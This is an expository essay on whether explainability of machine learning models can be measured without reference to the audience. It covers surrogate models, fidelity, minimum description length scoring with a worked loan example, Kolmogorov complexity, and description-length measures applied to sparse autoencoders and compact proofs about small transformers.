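# Is explainability measurable independently of the audience that receives it?

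## Black boxes, surrogate models and the question of the audience

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. It deals mostly with models that predict well but work in ways people cannot follow, such as large neural networks. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, give credit scores, insurance risk and health status as examples of what such models predict, so the people affected often have good reason to ask why.

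A common way to explain a black-box model is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it and offer the simpler one as the explanation. Some researchers propose to score explainability in bits, by adding the length of the simpler model to the information about the original that it leaves out. This sum has no term for the audience. The question here is whether a measure of explainability can do without such a term, and stating it precisely requires some vocabulary.

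### What makes a model a black box

A machine learning model is a function that takes in features of a case (such as a loan applicant's income and number of missed payments) and returns an output (such as refusing the loan). Training sets the parameters, the numbers inside the function. A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they do not understand, even if they can read its parameters.

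Papers define "black box" differently. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, reserves the term for models that an outsider can only query, with no access to the architecture or the weights. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) also includes models whose internals the observer knows but humans cannot understand. The wider definition is more useful for this question, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't make the model understandable.

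If a bank published every weight of its loan network, anyone with enough patience could reproduce any decision by multiplying and adding, layer after layer. They would end up with the output they already knew and a very long list of intermediate numbers. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, attribute the difficulty of understanding such decisions to the enormous number of parameters behind each one and to how abstract and disconnected from the real world these parameters often are. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, describe the internal structure of such models as exceedingly hard to understand even for their developers, who already have the weights.

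Size alone can make a model incomprehensible. A linear model, which adds up weighted features, is about as simple as models get. But *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) observes that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably comprehend why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

### Surrogates and fidelity

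A surrogate is a simpler model offered as an explanation because it imitates the black box's outputs. Three forms are common, and the loan example fits all of them.

A linear rule gives each feature a weight and compares the total with a threshold. For example, a lender might add one point for every 10,000 euros of income, subtract two for every missed payment, and approve at three points or more. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a branch ends in a verdict. A tree might refuse applicants with more than two missed payments, then check whether the others have an income above 30,000 euros. A rule list, which looks like the easiest of the three, is a column of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case decides it. Guidotti and colleagues warn that rule lists may be harder to interpret than separate rules, since each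 rule applies only when none of the rules above it do.

The simplest way to build a surrogate, which Burkart and Huber describe for a tree, is to run the black box on the training cases, record its predictions, and train the tree on those predictions instead of the true answers. The tree therefore learns what the black box predicts, which may be wrong.

A surrogate needs its own measure, fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the black box. Accuracy instead compares a model's outputs with the truth. Suppose that, for 1,000 past loans, the black box correctly predicted whether the borrower repaid in 900 cases, and the surrogate agrees with the black box in 950. The black box has an accuracy of 90% and the surrogate has a fidelity of 95%. The surrogate's own accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of its 50 disagreements are cases the black box got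 right. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would reproduce all of the black box's mistakes, which is desirable when the purpose is to explain the black box.

A global surrogate imitates the black box over its whole intended range of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one particular input. Fossemò and colleagues define "near" by a chosen distance measure and radius, so the local surrogate has to do well only on inputs within that radius of the particular input. A smaller region is easier to imitate, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) found that shrinking the region a surrogate covers allows a better trade-off between its complexity and its fidelity.

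The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME does the following:

1. It makes many variants of the text by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to the variants that stay closer to the original.
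4. It fits a linear rule to the results, using no more than a fixed number of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its 94% accuracy on held-out data made it seem trustworthy, but an explanation of one prediction, produced without looking inside the classifier, showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the message headers.

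*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) cautions that a simple surrogate may misrepresent a strongly nonlinear model. A surrogate may also lack the features needed to explain a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A surrogate that only represents patches of the image as present or absent cannot show that the label depends on the colour of the whole picture.

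### Counting in bits

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) credits the word to J. W. Tukey. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart, so a teletype with 32 symbols uses five bits per symbol (2⁵ = 32).

Entropy is the average number of bits an observer gains on learning the outcome of a random source whose probabilities are known. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

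$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads four times out of five has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, since its tosses are easier to predict. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write an object in a stated language or code. The one-rule surrogate "refuse if there are more than two missed payments" takes 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 bits in a code that offers 32 features, 16 thresholds and a choice of which side of the threshold gets the refusal. The same rule takes 15 bits in a code that offers 1,024 features. As Grünwald stresses in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, a description is always relative to some method of describing.

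Kolmogorov complexity uses the most expressive code available, a general-purpose programming language. It is the length of the shortest program that computes an object on a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. Grünwald's example is a string of 10,000 binary digits made by repeating 0001. A one-line program of about forty characters prints it, or about 350 bits at eight bits per character. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that quotes the whole string. A string with four zeros for every one, in no particular order, falls between the two, at roughly 7,200 bits by the entropy figure above. No program can find the shortest program for every object, so anyone who wants an actual number has to use a more limited code.

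Entropy is a property of a source, while Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex each message is. A surrogate is a single object, so description length applies to it directly. Entropy measures how uncertain the black box's outputs remain over a population of inputs.

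Neither quantity measures meaning. Shannon deliberately excluded it because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending a message. By these measures, the record of 10,000 coin tosses contains far more information than the repeating string, though a reader would not normally learn more from it.

### Three things "explainability" can name

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* notes that whether a model counts as explainable depends heavily on the definition used. Much of the disagreement comes from using "explainability" to mean a property of the model, a property of an explanation, and an effect on a person.

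Explainability, treated as a property of the model, concerns whether a short and faithful surrogate exists. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines a quantity of this sort as the smallest number of bits $k$ such that some function with Kolmogorov complexity of at most $k$ stays within a tolerated error $\delta$ of the model $f$. This number exists even if nobody has found such a function.

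Fidelity is a property of an explanation, that is, of one particular surrogate that somebody has produced. The same is true of the rough measures of size that Guidotti and colleagues collect from the literature, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. A surrogate can score badly on these measures without the model itself being any less explainable, because a better surrogate may exist.

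An explanation's effect on a person is any change it produces in them, such as becoming better at predicting the model's outputs or at telling when to distrust it. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that diagnoses flu, where the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check that list against what she knows about flu, but a reader with no medical knowledge who receives the same list cannot.

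A surrogate model's complexity is easily confused with its interpretability to people. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and that humans consider interpretable by some criterion. He then replaces the criterion with a limit on Kolmogorov complexity, and interprets that limit as the cognitive capacity available for understanding. But the number of bits a surrogate needs depends on the surrogate and the chosen computer, so any claim that a person can take in that many bits needs evidence from people. Ribeiro and colleagues are more careful and call the corresponding term in LIME's formula a measure of complexity, as opposed to interpretability.

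### What independence from the audience would require

The audience, or receiver, is whoever gets the explanation, human or machine, together with their knowledge, abilities and purpose. We can test whether a measure of explainability is independent of the audience by holding the black box, the surrogate, the code, the inputs and every other setting fixed and changing only the receiver, for example by replacing the loan officer with the loan applicant, or both with a computer program. The measure is independent of the audience if no such swap can change its value, and audience-relative otherwise.

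The depth of a decision tree can be measured independently of the audience, because a tree four questions deep has the same depth for every reader, whereas the number of minutes needed to trace a case through the tree depends on who is reading it.

A measure that passes the test still depends on choices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats explanations as surrogate models, lists what the measurer has to settle: which questions the surrogate must answer and how often each one counts, which surrogates are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. Different choices can give different scores even when the reader stays the same. A loan surrogate might have a fidelity of 95% over all applicants and 70% over the self-employed. Someone has to choose the population, but after that the figure is the same for every reader. Similarly, an average temperature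 depends on which weather stations are chosen, not on who looks it up.

The awkward cases are settings that someone chooses with a reader in mind, such as LIME's cap on the number of words. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the cap could grow to whatever the user can handle, though they keep it constant in their paper. The length of the explanation passes the test if the cap is constant, but fails if the cap adapts to each user. Burkart and Huber bring in the reader even earlier. They describe interpretable models as those that the model's target group understands in their entirety, so a group of people helps to decide which surrogates are admissible before any counting starts. Changing the reader can change the score if drawing up the list of admissible surrogates is part of the measurement, but not if the list is a fixed input. The test therefore has to be applied to each setting separately,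 to check whether the measure itself takes the setting from the receiver or whether someone merely had a receiver in mind when fixing it.

The intuition that complexity belongs to the thing described, which Grünwald and Vitányi express by calling it "an objective attribute of the described object alone", is in tension with the intuition that an explanation is always an explanation to someone. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest something close to the second view when they write that interpretability depends on the target audience.

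## Scoring an explanation in bits

Scoring a surrogate in bits takes five steps:

1. Choose a class of surrogates, such as decision trees, and a code for writing them down.
2. Fit one surrogate from that class to the black box's outputs.
3. Count the bits it takes to write the surrogate in the code. This is its description length.
4. Count the bits it takes to correct the surrogate wherever it disagrees with the black box. This is the residual.
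5. Add the two counts to get the two-part score.

A lower score is better. Someone who has both the surrogate and the corrections can recover every output of the black box exactly. The score is therefore the length of a complete record of what the black box does, made up of a pattern (the surrogate) and a list of exceptions to it (the corrections).

XAI researchers were already trading simplicity against fidelity, but in other units. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes LIME as minimising the sum of the surrogate's complexity and its mismatch with the black box. For a linear surrogate, complexity is the number of non-zero weights, while mismatch is measured by comparing the two models' outputs. The formula doesn't specify how much the mismatch must fall to justify an extra weight. If both terms are in bits, an extra question in a tree is worth adding when it shortens the residual by more bits than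 it adds to the tree.

### The minimum description length principle

The sum comes from statistics. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978, in a paper that *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) calls seminal. The idea behind it is that any regularity in data makes a shorter description of the data possible, so people can look for regularities by looking for short descriptions. In Grünwald's statement of the two-part version, the best hypothesis $H$ for the data $D$ is the one that minimises

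$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number that describe the data with the hypothesis's help.

Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to $n$ points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large deviations, which also take bits to describe. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ can pass exactly through all the points but requires many coefficients. The total number of bits is smallest for a fairly simple curve in between, which leaves small deviations.

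*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) treats this as a problem of sending a message. Two people have the same table of cases, but the second person's copy lacks the last column, which gives the class of each case. The first person could send the column as it stands, which takes one bit per row if there are two classes. Alternatively, the first person could send a decision tree for the second to apply to the other columns, along with a list of the rows the tree gets wrong. The best tree is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

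Scoring a surrogate means putting the black box's outputs in the last column. The purpose is then different from Quinlan and Rivest's, which was to find trees that classify new cases well. A tree that matches every row of a noisy table often classifies new cases badly because it has learned the noise. A black box that always gives the same answer to the same input has no noise to learn, so the only reason to stop short of an exact copy would be that the exact copy is too long.

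The message in the puzzle goes to an imaginary receiver who has the list of inputs and knows the code. Her knowledge is the same for every surrogate and every real reader, so replacing the loan officer with the applicant does not change the score.

Some surrogates return probabilities instead of a single prediction. Encoding an output of the black box then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the surrogate gave that output. Grünwald considers this the only reasonable choice for probabilistic hypotheses. An output takes 0.15 bits if the surrogate gave it a probability of 90%, and 3.3 bits if the probability was 10%.

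Statisticians have since moved away from two-part messages. Such messages are generally not the shortest available, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out, and the choice of $L(H)$ is open to argument. Grünwald describes a "refined" MDL in which one code covers a whole family of hypotheses, so no particular hypothesis has to be written down. This works well for comparing families, but a surrogate must be written down to serve as an explanation, so anyone who wants to score explanations has a reason to keep the two-part version.

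### A loan model with 1,024 possible applicants

Suppose a lender's model considers ten yes/no attributes. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, and the model approves 512 of them. A plain table of its verdicts takes 1,024 bits, one for each combination, so a surrogate compresses the verdicts only if its two-part score is below 1,024 bits.

The model mostly follows a simple rule of approving applicants who have at least two of three things: a high income, no missed payments and a guarantor. These three attributes divide the combinations into eight blocks of 128. In every block, the model breaks the rule for four combinations, and the other seven attributes determine which four.

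The code for trees is a simplified version of Quinlan and Rivest's. Each node costs one bit, which marks it as a question or a leaf. Each question costs another $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits to pick out one of the ten attributes, and each leaf costs another bit for its verdict. A tree with $q$ questions has $q+1$ leaves, so its description length is

$$(2q+1) + q\log_2 10 + (q+1) \approx 2 + 6.32q.$$

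The residual starts with ten bits for the number of errors, $e$. Once the receiver knows that number, she only needs to know which set of $e$ combinations the tree gets wrong, and there are $\binom{1024}{e}$ such sets. The residual is therefore

$$10 + \log_2 \binom{1024}{e}.$$

She does not need the right answers as well, because if a yes is wrong, the right answer must be no. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same kind of binomial index for the second part of the message.

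The first tree splits only on income, approving applicants with a high income and refusing the rest. Among high-income applicants, it misclassifies all but the four exceptions in one block, which is 124 errors, and makes four errors in each of the other three blocks, for a total of 136. It makes another 136 errors among low-income applicants.

The second tree contains the whole rule. Its first question is about income, its second is about missed payments, and its third, used only when the first two answers conflict, is about a guarantor. The tree has five questions in total because the second and third each appear on two branches. Its only errors are the 32 exceptions.

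The third tree keeps growing until it makes no errors. It needs seven questions to separate the eight blocks. If each quarter of a block contains one exception, each block then needs three questions to separate its quarters and five more in each quarter to isolate the exception. That is 23 questions per block and $7 + 8 \times 23 = 191$ in total.

| Tree | Fidelity | Description length | Residual | Two-part score |
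|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73.4% | 8.3 bits | 860.0 bits | 868.3 bits |
| Five questions | 96.9% | 33.6 bits | 211.6 bits | 245.2 bits |
| 191 questions | 100% | 1,209.5 bits | 10.0 bits | 1,219.5 bits |

Of the three trees, the one-question tree is the shortest, the five-question tree has the best score, and only the 191-question tree is exact. The exact tree takes more bits than the plain table. Its extra questions add about 37 bits for each exception they remove, while listing an exception takes less than 7 bits.

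Quinlan and Rivest found the same effect in a small table of 14 Saturday mornings, each labeled suitable or unsuitable for an unnamed activity. A tree that classified all 14 correctly took 18.2 bits, plus 5.6 bits to say that there were no exceptions, while sending the labels directly took 14 bits. By their measure, the best tree had no questions, only a single leaf that labeled every morning suitable.

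The total does not show how many bits describe the rule and how many list exceptions, which matters for explanation. Of the loan model's 245 bits, 212 are a list of exceptions that no reader would learn much from. A different black box that some 37-question tree reproduces exactly would score nearly the same with that tree, $2 + 6.32 \times 37 + 10 \approx 246$ bits. A reader would probably find its long rule without exceptions very different to deal with from the loan model's short rule with scattered exceptions.

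### A weighted sum or a whole curve

Quinlan and Rivest tried weighting the two parts differently by minimising $t + cd$, where $t$ is the number of bits for the tree and $d$ the number for the exceptions. Setting $c$ to 2 is roughly like duplicating every row of the table. This increases the penalty for errors, which favours larger trees.

Their results varied by data set. On the Endgame data, raising $c$ from 1 to 2 enlarged the tree from 15 leaves to 35 and cut its error rate on unseen cases from 17.9% to 11.5%. At $c = 8$ the tree had 71 leaves and the error rate was 12.0%. On the LED data, the tree grew from 83 leaves to 95 and the error rate stayed at about 27%. Quinlan and Rivest admitted that they had "little theory or justification" for any value other than 1.

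In the loan example, which tree scores best depends on the weight. The 191-question tree scores better than the five-question tree once $c$ is above about 5.8. At the other extreme, if each bit of the tree counted as much as 30 bits of residual, the best score would go to a tree with no questions, which takes 2 bits and gives every applicant the same answer.

Quinlan and Rivest could compare weights by checking how well the resulting trees classified new cases. Someone scoring explanations has no such check unless they bring in a task or a reader. As with LIME's cap on words, the score stays independent of the audience if everyone is scored with the same weight, even an arbitrary one, but not if the weight adapts to each reader.

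Another option is to report the lowest error achievable at every length, which avoids choosing a weight. Poyiadzi and colleagues draw this as a Pareto frontier, the set of surrogates that can't be made simpler without losing fidelity, or more faithful without adding complexity. Different users can then set different limits. One might want the most accurate linear model with at most $k$ non-zero weights, while another might set a minimum accuracy and see how much complexity it requires. Users' needs determine which point they choose after the curve is drawn.

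The idea is older than XAI. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* relates three curves, each plotted against the complexity allowed to a model: how well the best model fits the data, how much randomness remains, and how long the shortest two-part code is. The lowest point of the third curve is the best two-part score.

### Least error and least complexity

Rao uses a curve as well, and defines two functions for reading it. Write $K(g)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of a surrogate $g$ and $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ for its error as an imitation of the black box $f$. The explanation error function gives the least error that any surrogate of at most $k$ bits can achieve:

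$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g).$$

The explanation complexity function gives the fewest bits that keep the error within a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\kappa_f(\delta) = \min\{k : \text{some } g \text{ with } K(g) \le k \text{ has } \mathcal{E}(f,g) \le \delta\}.$$

Rao's duality theorem says that these carry the same information:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) \le \delta \iff k \ge \kappa_f(\delta).$$

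If some surrogate of at most $k$ bits has error at most $\delta$, then $\kappa_f(\delta)$, the fewest bits that achieve that tolerance, is at most $k$. Conversely, if $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is at most $k$, the surrogate that meets the tolerance with $\kappa_f(\delta)$ bits also fits within $k$ bits, so the least error at $k$ bits is at most $\delta$. A best surrogate exists because there are only finitely many programs of at most $k$ bits.

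The loan model illustrates this if the tree code stands in for Kolmogorov complexity. With a budget of 35 bits, the best tree makes 32 errors out of 1,024, or 3.1%. A budget of 25 bits allows only three questions, and the best such tree applies the two-out-of-three rule to high-income applicants and refuses everyone else, which makes 152 errors, or 14.8%. Conversely, an error tolerance of 5% requires 34 bits, and a tolerance of 15% requires 21. Either function is enough to show that no tree of at most 30 bits has an error of at most 5%.

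Rao measures error as a distance between outputs instead of as bits of correction, so he has no residual and no total. He allows either the average error over a population of inputs or the worst error on any single input. For yes/no verdicts, the five-question tree scores as badly as the one-question tree on the worst-case measure, because each is completely wrong about at least one person. Only an exact tree scores better.

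Rao also proves general limits on how fast these curves can fall. The definitions alone separate the measurement from the decision about what counts as good enough. The black box, the code and the measure of error determine the curve. A regulator or a lender still has to pick $k$ or $\delta$, and the curve gives no basis for preferring one point over another.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest program

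Rao's functions are defined exactly, but nobody can calculate them in general, because no program can calculate $K$, however fast the computer. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this with a version of Berry's paradox. In that paradox, the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" seems to define the number in fewer than twenty words.

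Suppose a program could calculate $K$. Someone could then write a second program that goes through the whole numbers in order and stops at the first one whose complexity is at least $2n$ bits. This search program only has to contain the method for calculating $K$, which has a fixed length, and the number $n$. If the fixed part took 5,000 bits and $n$ were one million, which takes 20 bits to write, the search program would be about 5,020 bits long. Yet it would print a number whose shortest program is at least two million bits long. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate $K$.

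Anyone who tries to find the shortest program by brute force meets the same obstacle. They could run every program shorter than the best one they have and check whether any produces the same output. But some of those programs would never stop, and there is no general way to distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

The length of any program that reproduces the object is still an upper bound on the object's complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi report that a computer can approach the length of the shortest two-part code through a series of estimates that only improve, but cannot do this for the function that gives the best fit at each level of model complexity. They measure fit by how typical the data are of the model, whereas Rao uses error, so the result does not carry over directly to his curve. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) surveys attempts to approximate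 $K$ and argues that some are viable and others are not.

In practice, researchers replace the general-purpose programming language with a weaker code in which they can always find the shortest description. The loan example does this with trees. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) uses MDL as a computable approximation of Kolmogorov complexity to describe the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and it uses the two-part sum where it cannot use a one-part code. When several descriptions in a code produce the same function, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) assigns the function the length of the shortest one, so adding a redundant question to a tree does not increase the function's length.

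Rao makes a similar substitution for the usual surrogates. He estimates that the complexity of a linear model with $n$ features grows at most in proportion to $n \log n$, and that of a tree with $m$ nodes at most in proportion to $m \log m$. The constant factors are unknown, so these estimates can't give a score for a particular tree. They are upper bounds because they come from writing the whole model out, and a very regular model may have a much shorter description.

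Grünwald accepts this because a practical method needs a restricted code, and any restricted code will miss some regularities. Suppose a model approves all applicants with an even number of yes answers and no others. A programmer could write that rule in one line, but an exact tree would need all 1,023 possible questions and about 6,469 bits. In the tree code, the model is therefore no easier to describe than the results of 1,024 coin tosses. A different code would give a different result, even though the black box and the reader are the same.

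Even with a computable code, analysts may not find the best surrogate. Quinlan and Rivest thought that finding the best tree under their measure was probably too hard because there are so many candidates. Their program first grew a large tree, at each step choosing the question that gave the shortest total message, and then cut off branches wherever this shortened the message. The resulting tree's score is an upper bound on the black box's best possible score. A more thorough search might find a tree with a lower score, so two analysts with the same audience in mind can report different scores for the same model.

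### Other scores that need no user

Many researchers measure explainability without using people or bits. In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) divide metrics into subjective, objective and computational ones. Subjective metrics cover things such as a user's trust or satisfaction, objective metrics cover things such as how quickly and accurately a user completes a task, and computational metrics are calculated from a formula. They propose a set of computational metrics because these suit automated monitoring, where there is no user to ask. The metrics are also model-agnostic, needing only the model's predictions and an explanation method's output.

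One of them measures how few features account for most of a model's behaviour. An explanation method gives each feature a share of the total importance, and the metric is the smallest fraction of the features whose shares add up to, say, 80%. If three of the lender's ten attributes accounted for 80% of the importance, the score would be 0.3. A lower score means the model is easier to explain.

Another measure is the fidelity of a three-level surrogate tree. This is a single point on the curve of error against complexity, with tree depth in place of bits. The five-question loan tree has three levels, so the lender's model would score at least 96.9%. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a measure that fixes the error instead of the complexity. This "effective complexity", which Nguyen and Martínez proposed in 2020, is the least complexity that keeps an explanation acceptably faithful.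 It corresponds to Rao's $\kappa_f(\delta)$, although it applies to lists of important features and does not count bits.

Munoz and colleagues also measure "performance degradation", the difference in accuracy between the original model and the surrogate, divided by the average of the two accuracies. This is a weaker test than fidelity because the degradation is zero whenever the two models are equally accurate, even if they disagree on many cases.

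The simplest scores use only the size of the explanation. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists dozens of studies that do this. They count levels, nodes or leaves for trees, and the number of rules or the conditions in each one for rules. For explanations in ordinary language, they can count words or sentences. File size in bytes works for any kind of explanation and comes closest to description length, though it depends on the file format. None of these counts includes a residual, so the one-question loan tree scores better than the five-question tree on all of them, even though it makes 240 more errors.

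Nneke, Lloyd and Crockett (2023), in *Quantification of explainability in black box models using complexity measures*, plotted the complexity of explanations against model accuracy. They tested three complexity measures, based on different kinds of statistical relationship, on data about house prices, car prices and wind. By changing the models' hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, they could make the explanations less complex while keeping the same accuracy. A developer could therefore use a complexity score to choose between equally accurate models before any user has seen an explanation.

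The DFKI catalogue justifies measuring size on the grounds that smaller explanations are generally easier for people to understand. Counting nodes or bytes cannot confirm this, or show whether users would find the chosen model easier to understand.

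## Description length applied to the inside of neural networks

The surrogates in the loan example imitate a black box from the outside. Anyone with a network's weights can also look inside it, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this when they try to reverse-engineer trained networks. Since 2024, several have scored their explanations by length, usually in bits.

### Sending activations through a sparse autoencoder

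An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. In the language model GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each number is hard to interpret because it can help represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite these lists in a more readable form. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list, with one entry for each "feature" in a dictionary. Almost all the entries are zero. Its decoder stores a pattern of 768 numbers for each feature and adds up the patterns of the active features to roughly reconstruct the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. Researchers call the number of active features $L_0$ and often treat a low value as a sign that the result is interpretable.

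Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argued that this favours ever wider dictionaries. An autoencoder with more features to choose from can usually reach the same accuracy with fewer active ones, and $L_0$ counts only the active ones. At the extreme, the autoencoder is a lookup table with one dictionary entry for every activation in the dataset, and its $L_0$ is 1, an apparently ideal score.

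They proposed counting bits instead. Suppose someone wants to send a set of activations $x$ to a friend, who must be able to reconstruct them to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The sender transmits the decoder once, followed by the encoder's output $z$ for each activation. The description length is

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |Dec|_{\text{bits}},$$

and the best autoencoder is the one that achieves

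$$MDL_\varepsilon(x) = \min DL(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{where } Loss(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon.$$

The decoder corresponds to the surrogate in a two-part score and the encoder's outputs to the residual, although those outputs recover the activations only approximately.

If $D$ is the size of the dictionary and $B$ the number of bits for each active feature's strength, an activation with $L_0$ active features takes at most about $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits. Identifying each active feature takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a wider dictionary makes the description longer. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time, needs $65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405$ bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

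Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the lookup table, but they get this figure by multiplying $B$ by $\log_2 D$. The formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but the gap is much smaller, and they acknowledge that the comparison favors the autoencoder because it loses some information while the alternatives do not.

These figures also leave out the decoder. Its length is fixed, so its share of the message shrinks as the number of activations grows. At 8 bits per number, the decoder with 25,000 features takes about 154 million bits, or 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens. The lookup table would have around $10^{602}$ entries, and no dataset is large enough to make that negligible. Even for the ordinary autoencoder, a person would have to learn the dictionary to read the explanation, yet it adds almost nothing to the score.

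Their experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and sparsities to the same mean squared error, 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the strengths of active features to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. Finally, they calculated the description length from the entropy of each feature.

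Narrow dictionaries with many active features produced small fragments of digits, while very wide dictionaries with few active features produced almost complete digits, much like the training images. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features resembled pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider strokes the more meaningful features. They judged this by looking at the images, and they propose description length partly to avoid expensive human ratings.

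Counting bits can also discourage an autoencoder from splitting features unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary with two entries has an average $L_0$ of 0.20 and needs 0.938 bits per input to say which are active. A dictionary with three entries, for "only A", "only B" and "both", has a lower $L_0$ of 0.19 but needs 0.954 bits. The extra entry therefore improves sparsity but lengthens the description. If A and B are instead active together on 9% of inputs, the three-entry dictionary needs only 0.598 bits and is better on both measures.

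### Independent additivity

Ayonrinde and colleagues did not think a short description was enough. They added a condition called independent additivity, which requires that the explanation of several features together be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one:

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

Someone who understands "blue" and "ball" separately should understand "blue ball" without having to learn anything about the combination. An ordinary autoencoder's decoder meets this condition because it only adds patterns together.

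This condition does not follow from compression, and it can make descriptions longer. In the example where A and B are usually active together, encoding them jointly takes 0.595 bits per input, compared with 0.938 for encoding them separately. The longer blog version of *Interpretability as Compression* accepts that powerful nonlinear autoencoders might compress activations further, but rejects them because nobody could interpret one feature without knowing the values of the others.

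The justification is that people can keep only a few concepts in mind at once, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues do allow one kind of dependence, in which a feature such as "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. They reason that people can naturally understand such a family of features as a unit.

Independent additivity is therefore a restriction adopted for human readers. Like a constant cap on words in LIME, it leaves the score the same for every reader as long as it stays fixed. But a program that could track millions of interactions would not need the restriction, and dropping it for that program could change the shortest admissible description.

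### Proof length and the tightness of a bound

Another way to test an explanation of a network is to measure how much it shortens a proof about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers (transformers are the type of network behind most language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

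The explanation of how these transformers work is short. A transformer attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to.

The brute-force proof of a transformer's accuracy runs it on all $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million inputs, without using the explanation at all. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases, but they must assume the worst about anything it leaves out. The result is a lower bound on accuracy, which falls when the explanation is incomplete. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, including these four:

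| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because the transformer's structure guarantees that the results for other inputs follow from these. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs skip many more cases. The better one separates some quantities into an average and a small deviation, so it needs to assume the worst case only for the deviation.

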